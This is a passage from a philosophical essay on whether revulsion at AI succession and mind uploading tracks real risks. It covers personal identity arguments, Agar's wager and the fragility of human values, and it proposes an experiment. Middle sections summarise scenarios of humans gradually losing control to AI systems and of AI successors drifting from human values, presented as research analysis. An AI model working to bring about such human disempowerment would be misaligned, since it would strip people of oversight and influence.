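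Chalmers thinks a better reply for optimists is to treat the scan as a fission, like an operation that puts the two halves of a brain into separate bodies. Dave would then survive as both, in Parfit's sense of what matters. This may reassure someone on the way into the clinic, but it helps the woman with the tea less, because after the fission there are two people with separate lives, and the injection kills one of them.

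Chalmers's argument on the other side replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work in the same way. If Dave₀ is the man before the first operation and Daveₙ is the man after *n* months, then it seems that

Dave₀ = Dave₁ = Dave₂ = … = Dave₁₀₀,

and Dave₁₀₀ has no biological brain left. Anyone who thinks that 1% is too much can divide the job into single neurons, and would then have to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person. Next, the surgeons work faster, finishing in hours, then minutes, then seconds. No particular increase in speed seems to be the one that kills Dave, so he should also survive if they replace everything at once.

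Arguments that proceed by small steps can go wrong. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough of them does. Survival might similarly come in degrees, or have no exact boundary. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that survival depends on the intermediate stages, just as a ship whose owner replaces its planks over many years is still the same ship, but an identical one built from scratch is a new ship.

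Chalmers leans towards optimism about surviving an upload, but would hesitate before a destructive one. He is reasonably confident that people would survive a gradual upload, and he predicts that most people will agree once they have seen friends go through it. They might well agree, but the uploads would report that the friends had survived whether or not they had.

### Whether gradual replacement is any safer

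Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that nobody can consistently accept gradual uploads as survival and reject scan-and-copy uploads as death. Wiley and Koene belong to organisations that work on brain preservation or emulation, and they would like people to accept both kinds of upload. They imagine a scan-and-copy upload that produces an artificial brain identical, atom for atom, to the one that gradual replacement would have produced. They then connect the two procedures through an imaginary third, in which artificial neurons replace all the biological ones at the same instant.

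Instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. An artificial neuron sits beside the one it replaces, perhaps 10 to 100 microns away, while a scanned brain may be rebuilt across the room. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a person should survive a move of microns but not a move of metres. A sharp cutoff at some distance would be arbitrary. If survival faded with distance, two identical brains would contain different proportions of the original person depending on how far each was from the original brain.

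They also argue that the tiny moves in gradual replacement add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres, so a few metres should not matter. The arithmetic is right, since 86 billion neurons moving 10 microns each would cover 860 kilometres. But when a million people in a crowd each take one step to the left, the crowd has moved one step, not hundreds of kilometres. Their argument about arbitrary limits is stronger without this claim.

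Instant and gradual replacement differ only in speed. Even a "gradual" upload that took 100 days would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second, and one that took a day would have to replace a million a second. Wiley and Koene again ask at what speed the person would no longer survive. They think the simplest answer is that speed makes no difference, since the finished brain is the same and no measurement could show that it now belonged to someone else.

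If they are right, the conclusion can be used to argue either that people survive uploading or that it kills them. Someone who is sure that the woman with the tea is about to die, and that an ordinary scan-and-copy upload would also have killed her, should conclude that gradual uploads kill people too.

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, the philosopher Weber rejects the step about speed. A car whose parts are replaced over twenty years is still the same car. But if a mechanic throws away every part on Monday and builds the same model from new parts on Tuesday, the owner has a new car. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. Old parts carry this causation forward, and a new part comes to do the same after it has worked with the rest for a while.

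His toy model has 100 parts, each of which takes three units of time to become old. If *r* is the number of parts replaced per unit of time, *k* the time a part takes to become old and *N* the number of parts, the share of old parts during the process settles at

1 − *rk*/*N*.

Replacing one part per unit of time keeps the share at 97%, replacing five keeps it at 85%, and replacing ten keeps it at 70%. Replacing everything at once reduces it to zero. On this account, gradual uploading turns one brain from flesh into silicon, whereas a scan-and-copy upload destroys one brain and builds another. Weber adds the widely held view that a person survives only if the brain, or whatever it has become, continues to exist and support a mental life.

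This answers Wiley and Koene's objection that a difference in speed explains nothing. It also means that whether an actual procedure kills the patient depends on *k*, and nobody knows how to measure how long an artificial neuron takes to become part of someone. If it takes a millisecond, even a one-minute upload would keep the share above 99.99%. If it takes a year, a 100-day upload would leave no old parts by the end, and the patient would have died, like the woman in the clinic.

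People who follow Parfit will also reject the requirement that the brain continue. Weber argues that it is reasonable to prefer gradual uploads, but he doesn't claim to have proved that they are survivable. He accepts that some procedures may leave no definite answer about whether the patient survived.

### How philosophers divide

In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked professional philosophers whether a person survives having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. Of the 1,017 who answered, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, and 28% towards the view that the person survives. The question did not distinguish gradual uploads from scan-and-copy ones.

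Some of those who answered "death" may have doubted that the emulation would be conscious. A question about Parfit's kind of teletransporter, which builds a replica from new matter, helps to separate that doubt from the worry that the original person has died, because the replica has an ordinary living brain. On that question, 40% chose death and 35% chose survival. Doubts about machine consciousness can't explain the 40%, but they could explain much of the 14-point difference in "death" answers between the two questions. The comparison is rough because different groups answered them.

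Philosophers' answers also correlate with their theories of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of those who favoured a psychological theory thought people would survive teletransportation and 22% thought they would die. Among those who favoured a biological theory, 12% thought people would survive and 70% thought they would die.

Life-extension enthusiasts give yet another answer. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public.

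When specialists are this divided, someone deciding whether to upload would find it hard to justify being nearly certain either way, even though none of these percentages is the probability that a person would survive uploading.

### Whether judgements about such cases can be trusted

Some philosophers think all these arguments rest on worthless evidence, namely reactions to imaginary cases. Kathleen Wilkes objected that such cases are too far from real life for ordinary concepts to apply. Bernard Williams had raised a different problem in 1970. If doctors moved your memories and character into another body, you would probably expect to go with them. But if doctors told you they would wipe your memories and character and then hurt your body, you would probably dread the pain. These reactions seem to conflict over whether you go with your mind or stay with your body.

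*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* tests whether people contradict themselves in this way. The researchers gave variants of Williams's two stories to American participants online. They dropped more than half for failing to follow the instructions or answer the comprehension questions correctly, which left 733 in the first round and 1,109 in the second. Most participants judged that they would survive in every version, even when the procedure went wrong and preserved neither their psychology nor their body. Stating outright that no stream of consciousness connected the patient before and after the procedure made no detectable difference.

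The researchers see no inconsistency here, and so no sign of a special bias. They suggest that people think survival requires very little, perhaps only a bare soul that can outlast both memory and body.

Consistency is a weak reason to trust these judgements, because we can't learn much about what survival requires from people who answer "survived" in almost any circumstances. Participants did respond to some losses, since fewer expected to survive a brain transplant that failed to preserve their memories and values. But none of the stories involved a computer, and the question "Do you survive the procedure?" may have sounded medical. A living patient with no memories has survived an operation in the ordinary sense.

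The phrase "a different person" is also ambiguous. A man who loses his conscience in an accident may seem "a different person", but he still owes his debts and can use his old passport. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) describes a Lithuanian study that avoided this ambiguity, because Lithuanian has separate phrases for being the very same thing and being just like it. When the wording made clear that the question was about the very same person, participants were more likely to say that someone who had lost his memories was still the same.

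Everett and colleagues asked 290 Americans to imagine that a mad scientist had put a loved one's brain into a stranger's body. 18% said that neither patient was their loved one when the operation caused no psychological changes, and 40% said so when both patients had lost their moral consciences. The researchers take this, along with the participants' answers about whom to save, as evidence that people are thinking of something like identity, not just similarity. Still, someone who says an upload "wouldn't be me" may mean that she would have died, or only that life in a computer would change her.

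So intuitions cannot settle who survives an upload, and the theories disagree. People may have to choose without an answer.

### Agar's wager

The philosopher Agar starts from that uncertainty in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011). He sets up a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to move their minds into computers, and John Searle, who thinks no computer can have a mind. Agar assumes that uploading destroys the brain, which gives four possible outcomes.

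| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is you | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live, with whatever enhancements a biological brain allows | You live, with the same enhancements, and have avoided death |
| You upload | You live longer, free of disease and with a greatly enhanced intellect | You are dead, and a machine that feels nothing has replaced you |

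Agar argues that refusing to upload is the rational choice for anyone who has something to lose. He thinks that even for someone who is 80% confident that Kurzweil is right, and who argues for Kurzweil's view enthusiastically, the remaining 20% doubt is enough to make uploading irrational.

The table leaves out a further way to die. The upload might be conscious and still be somebody else, as in the twin case. So the chance of surviving is

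*s* = P(conscious) × P(it is you, given that it is conscious).

Someone who puts the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.6 has a 48% chance of surviving. Now let *B* be the value of the life she would have if she refused, and *U* the value of her life as an upload if she survived, with death counting as zero. Uploading is the better bet when *sU* is greater than *B*, or

*s* > *B*/*U*.

The next table applies this to some invented cases, measured in years of good ordinary life.

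| Person | Value of refusing (*B*) | Value of surviving as an upload (*U*) | Chance of survival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, small gain | 50 | 60 | 83% |
| Healthy, doubled value | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Healthy, enormous gain | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Dying | 1 | 60 | About 2% |

With a 48% chance of surviving, the healthy person should refuse in the first two cases and accept in the third, and the dying person should accept. With Agar's own figure of an 80% chance of surviving, the healthy person should refuse only when the gain is small. A 20% chance of death justifies refusing only if life as an upload would be worth less than 1.25 times her current life.

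Agar therefore tries to show that the gain is smaller than it looks. Most people would rather have a one in ten chance of a million dollars than a one in a thousand chance of a hundred million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million satisfies most of their wishes. Modest enhancements to a biological brain might likewise satisfy most of a person's wishes. An enormously enhanced mind might also stop caring about what its owner now values. Agar suggests that parents would find the prospect of not caring about their children as chilling as the prospect of being unable to protect them.

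He also expects medicine to cure ageing before anyone can upload, so people considering uploading would have very long lives to lose. But he is guessing about which technology will come first, and he accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness. In the dying woman's case, uploading is the better bet under the wager.

Trying out the procedure would not remove the doubt. Agar imagines surgeons replacing only the part of the brain that does arithmetic. The patient multiplies five by five and becomes aware of the answer, but cannot tell whether the implant was thinking or merely delivering results to the rest of her mind. Asking the finished uploads would not remove the doubt either.

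### Replies to the wager

In the main reply to Agar, Neil Levy (2011) argues that people can't live by a rule against doing anything that might kill them, because too many actions might. He also thinks uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes. According to a summary of the debate published by the IEET, a technology think tank, Levy takes no position on whether uploading would be rational.

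Levy's first objection works against the simple version of the wager, in which any doubt is reason enough not to upload, because people drive to work despite a tiny chance of dying on the way. It doesn't work against the version with numbers, because the chance that an upload is not you could easily be one in two. His second objection is about the size of that chance, but it is hard to argue that the chance is small when philosophers are divided.

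One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Agar's paper called it "fundamentally confused" to assign a probability to whether you go on or something else replaces you. If Parfit is right, there may be no further fact to be uncertain about once we know what the upload remembers and feels. But we can doubt that Parfit is right, and *s* should include that doubt. The commenter's point also doesn't settle whether the upload feels anything.

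It may be true, as a sceptic could add, that nobody can prove the person who wakes tomorrow will be the one who fell asleep tonight, but people have to sleep and can choose not to upload.

The same LessWrong discussion raises a risk that strengthens the wager. The essayist Gwern noted that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies for aeons. Thornton's participants also ranked abuse as their greatest concern. A serious chance of such abuse lowers *U* in the formula and could make it negative. If *U* were negative, even the dying woman should refuse, and uploading would be worse for her if the upload really was her.

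### What the wager covers

Of the worries that might lie behind repugnance at replacement, this one most clearly supports a sound argument. A healthy person already has a good life. Her upload might not be conscious or might not be her, she could not test for either beforehand, and she could not go back if she was wrong. She should therefore refuse to upload unless the gain is very large. She does not need to know which theory of identity is true to reach this conclusion, and the reasoning does not depend on feeling revulsion.

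Revulsion adds little to the worry that an uploaded person has died. "It would just be a copy" is among the first things people say about uploading, so most people who recoil because of this worry can already name the risk.

The argument is about choosing to upload, and it has no force against AI succession, where the successors do not claim to be anyone who has died. The two overlap only in the future Torres describes, where technologists hope to take over by uploading themselves. If uploads are not the people they came from, a population that uploaded together would die out while its replacements believed they had survived. The wager also gives a healthy person no reason to condemn a dying stranger who decides to take the chance.

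If revulsion at uploading responds to the risk of death, it should be stronger when the procedure destroys the brain at once than when surgeons replace it gradually, and weakest when the original person is left unharmed. It should also be stronger when people imagine their own upload than when they hear about a willing stranger's. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes earlier work which found that people's judgements of survival did not differ significantly between stories about "you" and stories about someone else. A stronger feeling about one's own upload would therefore probably reflect having more at stake rather than a different opinion about who survives.

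The existing data hardly test these predictions. In Laakasuo's studies, the death of the scientist's body made no detectable difference, but the upload was always gradual and always someone else's. Thornton's participants imagined their own upload, and most worried that it would be "not truly you".

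## Checking the worry that human values would slowly be lost

Even if the AI civilisation in the story of peaceful succession is conscious and happy, and nobody died early to make room for it, it could have no interest in anything people have cared about. Its members might never tell a joke, keep an inconvenient promise, or wonder about a question with no practical use. A reader who recoils from the story might be responding to that loss.

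Values here are the things people care about for their own sake. Someone who works only for the money values what the money buys, not the work.

### A future without boredom

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this worry its best-known form in the 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". Yudkowsky claims that human values have many parts, and that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by those values, passed on reliably and in detail.

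Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It works out the best experience it can have and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, though neither the discovery nor the friend exists. A civilisation that kept everything except consciousness would be another case.

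Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without getting bored. Boredom can keep a creature from missing better opportunities by sticking to a routine, but a machine needs to explore only as a means of finding the best option. It can stop searching when the likely gain no longer justifies the effort, then repeat the best option it has found. People want some variety even when they already know which restaurant is best. Evolution happened to give humans that taste, and other minds need not share it.

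This reasoning applies to a single mind with a fixed goal and no rivals. Many minds competing in a changing world would have to keep exploring, so something like curiosity might survive, though only for as long as it helped them compete. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasant experience matters, also has no obvious reason to see the endless replay as a disaster. How much is lost when one value disappears depends on how the values combine.

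### Adding or multiplying

Suppose that what makes a future good has ten parts, and that successors keep a share *x* of each. If the parts add up,

*V* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀) / 10.

If they multiply,

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*₁₀.

| What the successors keep | Value if the parts add | Value if the parts multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all ten parts | 90% | 35% |
| All of nine parts and 90% of the tenth | 99% | 90% |
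| All of nine parts and none of the tenth | 90% | 0% |
| 99% of each part per generation, after ten generations | 90% | 37% |

The additive model is right if each part is worth having by itself. Music would then keep its value in a world without humor, and more friendship could make up for less music. The multiplicative model is right if the other parts are worthless whenever one is missing. Some values do seem to depend on each other like this, since a friendship is worth much less if one of the friends is only pretending. But hardly anyone would call friendship worthless in a world without humor.

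The truth is probably a mixture, in which some parts of human value multiply the rest and others only add to the total. Suppose that consciousness multiplies the sum of nine other equal parts. Losing humour, one of the nine, would then remove about 11% of the total, while losing consciousness would remove all of it. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he claims only that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be ruinous. Anyone designing successors would need to know which values these are, and philosophers have no agreed list.

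### How narrow the target may be

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse lean towards multiplication in *Better Futures*, a series of essays Forethought published in 2025. They compare the future to a person's life. Someone with good health, money and close relationships but severe depression is only one problem away from the best kind of life, yet may be hardly better off than average.

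They also offer a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the future's value averages only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the alternatives has a value of 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them has a value of 0.48. So a future most people would count as a success could have about 7% of the value of an excellent one.

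That result assumes the factors are independent. If a civilisation that was wise about one thing were equally wise about all five, the average value would be one in six, more than five times as high.

To show how easily things could go wrong, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like on a restored Earth. Its people might still treat vast numbers of conscious digital workers as property, or ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. A different future could be full of blissful machines that never learn or choose anything, which would be wonderful if only pleasure matters but catastrophic if achievement and friendship matter too. Often, no outcome is good according to every reasonable moral view.

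How narrow the target looks also depends on how one measures value. Moorhouse and MacAskill count a future as less than half as good as the best if having it for certain would be worse than a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Many people would be horrified to bet the common-sense utopia on that coin toss, so by their values it is more than half as good as the best future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think such easygoing views are hard to defend. They take more seriously the view that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. On that view, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, because humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Some readers will see this result as a reason to reject the view. Moorhouse warns, in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, that a future worth a tiny fraction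 of the best one need not be barren or hollow.

If the target is so narrow that most possible futures miss it, a future in which humans stay in charge will probably miss it too. The argument is a good reason to care about which values guide the future, but it doesn't show that AI successors would do worse than our own descendants. Showing that would require a reason to expect human values to erode faster under AI succession than under continued human control.

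### Losing values through competition

*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes how competition could change successors' values even if nobody wanted it to. Moravec, the roboticist whose thought experiment became the story of Henry's upload, looks forward to superhuman machines. He expects automated companies to support humans on Earth through a long and comfortable retirement, with laws built so deeply into their characters that they have no wish to cheat.

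But some of the machines would settle in space, along with humans who had turned themselves into something else. The built-in laws would gradually matter less to settlers far from human voters. The settlers would constantly redesign themselves but rarely alter a "constitution" of basic principles. Those with more effective constitutions would become more numerous, so that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter". Rivals would probably eat any settler that fell behind, and reuse its matter and its useful thoughts. Moravec adds that this may be the routine fate of humans who stay on Earth too long.

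Selection can work without conflict. Suppose one group of successors starts with 99% of all resources and spends part of its income on music, ceremonies and the care of its weaker members, so its resources grow by only 1% a year. A second group starts with the other 1% and spends nothing on such things, so its resources grow by 3% a year. The second group overtakes the first after about 235 years. After 500 years, the first group has about half a percent of the total, although neither group has attacked the other or changed its mind about what matters.

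Competition removes only the values that put their holders at a net disadvantage. Moravec expects decency to survive because immortal beings with excellent memories would refuse to deal with known cheats. Art has less protection. In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander suggests that art may come mostly from people's drive to signal to one another, which AIs with a different kind of individuality might lack.

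The competition could also stop early. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first settlers could keep them permanently. The settlers' values might then stay as they were, including any mistakes.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose influence here on Earth without any contest between rival successors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this in six steps:

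1. Economies, cultures and states serve human wishes fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on track partly through deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
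5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich industry buys favourable laws.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Businesses make what people want mostly because people have money to spend, which they have mostly because businesses need their work. If AI did that work, the money now paid to workers would by default go elsewhere.

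States also need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared along with them. If AI systems could spread an ideology by themselves, it could survive even if it ruined every human who believed it.

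Human values could slowly be lost without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because firms and governments that keep humans in charge fall behind rivals that don't. The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

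AI might not even have been in control at the end. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people can lose this ability simply because AI disrupts what they were doing, without any AI gaining it.

People can lose power without losing their values. Kulveit and colleagues compare a mild version of their scenario to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little influence over the states around them but whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing. Humans might similarly go on making music and raising children in a civilisation run by and for machines. Their values would survive, but only as long as that civilisation allowed it.

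Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this leave out how people would respond. Societies notice changes, argue about them and form movements to stop them. In Jedlička's view, these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, not resistance that would slow things down. People also act on what they expect. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing can start a panic that ruins it. Jedlička therefore expects the approach of powerful AI to cause serious social conflict, perhaps before machines can displace everyone.

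Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion, and they think AI could make it harder for people to organise. Neither side has measured how strong the resistance would be. But Jedlička's objection suggests a use for revulsion. A feeling shared by many people could start resistance even if few of them could explain the danger. The resistance would have to come while companies and governments still needed people.

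### Drift as improvement

Human values would change even without AI or uploading. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that since the beginning of agriculture most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. Often even the victims did not see that these things were wrong. Fixing the values of 1700 in place would have preserved all these practices, and fixing the values of the early 21st century might be the same kind of mistake.

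Some people therefore see succession as one more change of generation. Moravec wrote in *Robot* (1999) that intelligent machines that "share our goals and values" "can be viewed as children of our minds". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could add meaning to our lives, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we are gone.

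The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes further and argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction. He starts from a principle most people accept: it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. This holds even when our choice affects who will be born. A generation that wrecked the climate could not excuse itself by saying that its descendants would otherwise never have existed. Shiller sees no good reason to treat benefits differently, so he thinks we should also make a small sacrifice if it would make future lives much better, even if different beings would live those lives.

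Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait they like, and without human vices such as cruelty. These minds could fall in love and write novels but would not age or fall ill, and they might need fewer resources. He concludes that the "good and decent thing" would be to have artificial children instead of biological ones, until the last humans died in their company. He rules out force and suicide, and leaves open whether anyone has a duty to take part.

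He answers the obvious objections. If struggle and imperfection make lives better, designers can include the right amount of both. If medicine could perfect humans instead, he replies that building a good design is probably easier than repairing a bad one. If humans add to the world's diversity, artificial beings could be more diverse still, and a few small human communities could remain.

Shiller's argument depends heavily on its assumptions. If designers could choose every trait that matters, they could include boredom, humour and everything else, and the fragility of values would hardly matter. But Yudkowsky fears that designers will leave out something important without realising it. Shiller's argument also does little to show whether well-chosen traits would survive centuries of competition. He accepts that sceptics may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

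The comparison with children has the same weakness. A child is born with a human brain and grows up to get bored, laugh and feel embarrassed without anyone planning it. An AI system has only what its design and training happen to produce. Training on human text may pass on a great deal, but a system could still write movingly about friendship without caring about friends.

Past progress is also imperfect evidence that changes in values are good, because people tend to think history has led to the right values, whichever ones they inherit. Successors who had lost almost everything we value would think so too. Still, belief in progress rests on more than this bias. Opponents of slavery, for example, appealed to ideas about suffering and fairness that many of their listeners already accepted in other cases. When people change their values because of arguments and experience, there is some reason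 to think the new values are better, but that reason is absent when values spread because those who hold them grow by 3% a year instead of 1%.

So the worry is sound, but it does not count against every kind of successor. It is strongest when competition drives the succession, and weakest when people have a long time to find out what they value and can check that their successors value it too.

### What the feeling should respond to

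Shiller attributes people's repulsion at his proposal to an attachment to their own species, which he compares to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. If he is right, the repulsion should remain even when the successors have kept everything we value. If the repulsion is instead a response to the loss of values, it should grow as the successors' values differ more from ours, and it should not matter what the successors are made of.

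Suppose one society consists of biological humans whose ancestors bred and trained them for efficiency over many centuries. They never grieve, have no friends and treat slow workers as disposable. Another society consists of machines that mourn their dead, tell jokes and argue about justice. Someone who fears the loss of human values should find the humans more repellent than the machines.

| Successors | Revulsion if it responds to lost values | Revulsion if it comes from attachment to the species |
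|---|---|---|
| Humans with values like ours | Weak | Weak |
| Humans with alien values | Strong | Weak |
| AIs with values like ours | Weak | Strong |
| AIs with alien values | Strong | Strong |

Most frightening stories about AI belong in the last row, where both explanations predict the same reaction. The explanations predict different reactions in the two middle rows. The Helsinki studies of uploading and the experiments with Corion did not compare successors with different values, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

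Alexander tells two stories about the future. In one, AIs and cyborgs colonise the galaxy, argue about politics, make art that humans could not understand and remember their human forebears fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He could imagine siding with Page about the first and with Musk about the second. This fits the idea that lost values matter to him, but the second story also includes a massacre, which may explain some of his reaction. He also reports a "residual core of resistance" to AIs that have every quality he hopes for, but this comes from his objection to replacement by force, which again doesn't depend on what the successors are made of.

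People who read that machines share our values may not believe it, and may still picture something cold. For a proper test, researchers would therefore need to ask participants both what they thought the successors cared about and whether they found them repellent.

### Why slow change may go unfelt

Even a feeling that responded only to values might fail to detect this danger. People usually judge a new practice against what they are used to, and what they are used to changes. Let *v* be how far society's values have moved from today's, and let *r* be the point that people have come to regard as normal. Suppose *r* follows the kind of rule that describes simple learning:

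*r*(new) = *r*(old) + *β*(*v* − *r*(old)),

where *β* is the fraction of the gap that people get used to each year. If values move by a steady amount *d* every year, the gap that people feel never grows beyond

*d* / *β*.

Suppose the world changes by 100 points in total, and each year people get used to a fifth of the gap between how things are and what they consider normal. The gap reaches 100 points if the change happens overnight, but never exceeds 5 if the change is spread evenly over a century. Someone who recoils only from gaps above 10 would be horrified by the sudden change and feel nothing during the slow one, although the total change is the same. Experiments on habituation could show how fast people adapt. New generations would shrink the gap further, because children take the world they grow up in as normal.

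Prosperity and contentment would also help to hide the loss. Kulveit and colleagues expect that in the milder version of gradual disempowerment, the economy would boom and public services would improve. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people might be perfectly content in a future that had lost most of its potential, especially if they could engineer their own preferences or their children's. If no one felt revulsion in such a world, that would be very weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

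Statistics could partly make up for this, because they let people compare the present with a fixed starting point. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much of the most popular culture still comes from humans. But these figures would measure human influence, and people could keep their influence while their values changed.

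A reader of the succession story today feels the contrast because the story covers a century in a paragraph, so the reader can notice the loss more easily than the people who would live through it. But a short summary of good changes can be just as shocking. An English farmer of 1726 who heard a one-minute description of the present would learn that women sit as judges, that most people rarely go to church, and that many old people live far from their children. He might well recoil from all three, and he could not tell from the strength of his revulsion which of them were losses.

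## Varying the scenario to see whether the feeling follows the risk

The farmer of 1726 could not tell from his horror alone which features of the present were losses. A researcher could learn more by describing the present to many farmers, changing one detail at a time, and noting which changes reduced the horror. The same method can test the signal hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, repugnance at replacement should weaken when the scenario removes the risk.

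None of the uploading or AI studies described so far removes the three risks one by one and measures revulsion each time. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap, but its results would be easy to misread.

### Sixteen versions of one story

Every participant reads a story with the same basic plot. Over a century, people all over the world freely choose to have their brains scanned, their uploads gradually take over running the world, people have fewer and fewer children, and by the end no biological humans remain. This plot combines uploading with succession, so it can contain all three risks. Four details vary, and after the story participants complete a belief check on whether they accepted each one.

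| Detail | Reassuring version | Troubling version | Belief check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | The uploads have experiences as rich as any human's | The uploads behave in the same way but feel nothing | How likely is it that these uploads feel anything? |
| Continuity of the person | The scan is harmless, and people live out their natural lives afterwards | The scan destroys the brain | How likely is it that the scan ended anyone's life? |
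| Values | The uploads make music, tell jokes and mourn lost friends | The uploads do only what makes them more productive | How much do the uploads care about what people care about today? |
| Imagery | The scanner is a silent beam of light | The scanner coats the head in warm slime that hardens into a skin | How much danger does this type of scanner add? |

Four details with two versions each make 16 possible stories, and a computer randomly assigns each participant to one.

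The stories vary continuity by changing whether the scan is harmless, because almost everyone agrees that a woman who walks out of the clinic unharmed is still alive. Stating whether the upload is the same person would instead require readers to accept one side of a dispute that divides philosophers. It would also make a quarter of the stories incoherent, because an upload that feels nothing can hardly be someone who has survived.

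The stories include slime as a detail that should not matter. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* counts a detail as relevant to survival if there is a plausible reason why attending to it might matter. By that standard, the colour of someone's clothes is irrelevant, but the opinion of doctors in the story is relevant because readers may defer to them. The scientists in all sixteen stories should therefore express the same opinion of the procedure.

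Participants first rate how strongly they recoil from the story and, separately, how worried and how afraid it makes them. Then they write down what bothers them. They answer the belief checks afterwards, because those questions might suggest concerns they didn't already have.

Readers' written answers matter because the signal hypothesis is about people who cannot name the risk, and readers who are told that "the uploads feel nothing" already know what it is. To avoid naming the risk when varying the uploads' values, the story can describe an ordinary day among them without comment. If readers of the bleaker version recoil more, even though they never mention the missing jokes and music, that would suggest they responded to a loss they did not put into words. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the story itself affects who mentions what. No similar method works for consciousness,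 because the uploads behave identically in both versions.

The experiment also tests only whether revulsion responds to risks described in a story. It can't show that people would recoil more from real uploads that felt nothing than from conscious ones, so a positive result would support the signal hypothesis only moderately. A negative result would count heavily against it, because revulsion that didn't change even with a clearly described risk would be a poor guide to a hidden one.

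### What each explanation predicts

The researchers can summarise the results with the equation

*R* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*V* + *b*₄*S* + error,

where *R* is a participant's revulsion. *C*, *D*, *V* and *S* stand for consciousness, death, values and slime, and each equals 1 in the troubling version and 0 in the reassuring one. So *b*₁ is how much revulsion rises, on average, when the uploads feel nothing.

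Two additions help separate the explanations. Some participants read a seventeenth story with all three reassurances, but in this one many people decline the scan, so humanity continues alongside the uploads. All participants also rate their story again a month later.

| If the feeling is mainly | Stating a risk (*b*₁, *b*₂, *b*₃) | Slime instead of light (*b*₄) | Humanity continues | Ratings a month later |
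|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signal | Raises revulsion for at least one risk | Makes no difference | Makes little difference once the risks are gone | Similar |
| A bias towards the unpleasant-looking | Makes no difference | Raises revulsion | Makes little difference | Similar |
| Noise | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Unrelated to the first ratings |
| A preference for humans | Makes little difference | Makes no difference | Lowers revulsion a lot | Similar |

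Real results would probably be mixed. If stating that the uploads feel nothing raised revulsion by half a point and the slime raised it by a full point, revulsion would be partly a response to whether the uploads are conscious and partly an overreaction to slime. Someone judging the risks could then give revulsion at the messier procedures less weight than revulsion at the clean ones.

The slime tests for only one kind of bias. A dislike of anything unfamiliar would raise revulsion equally in all sixteen stories, however their details varied, so it needs separate tests.

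### How many people it would take

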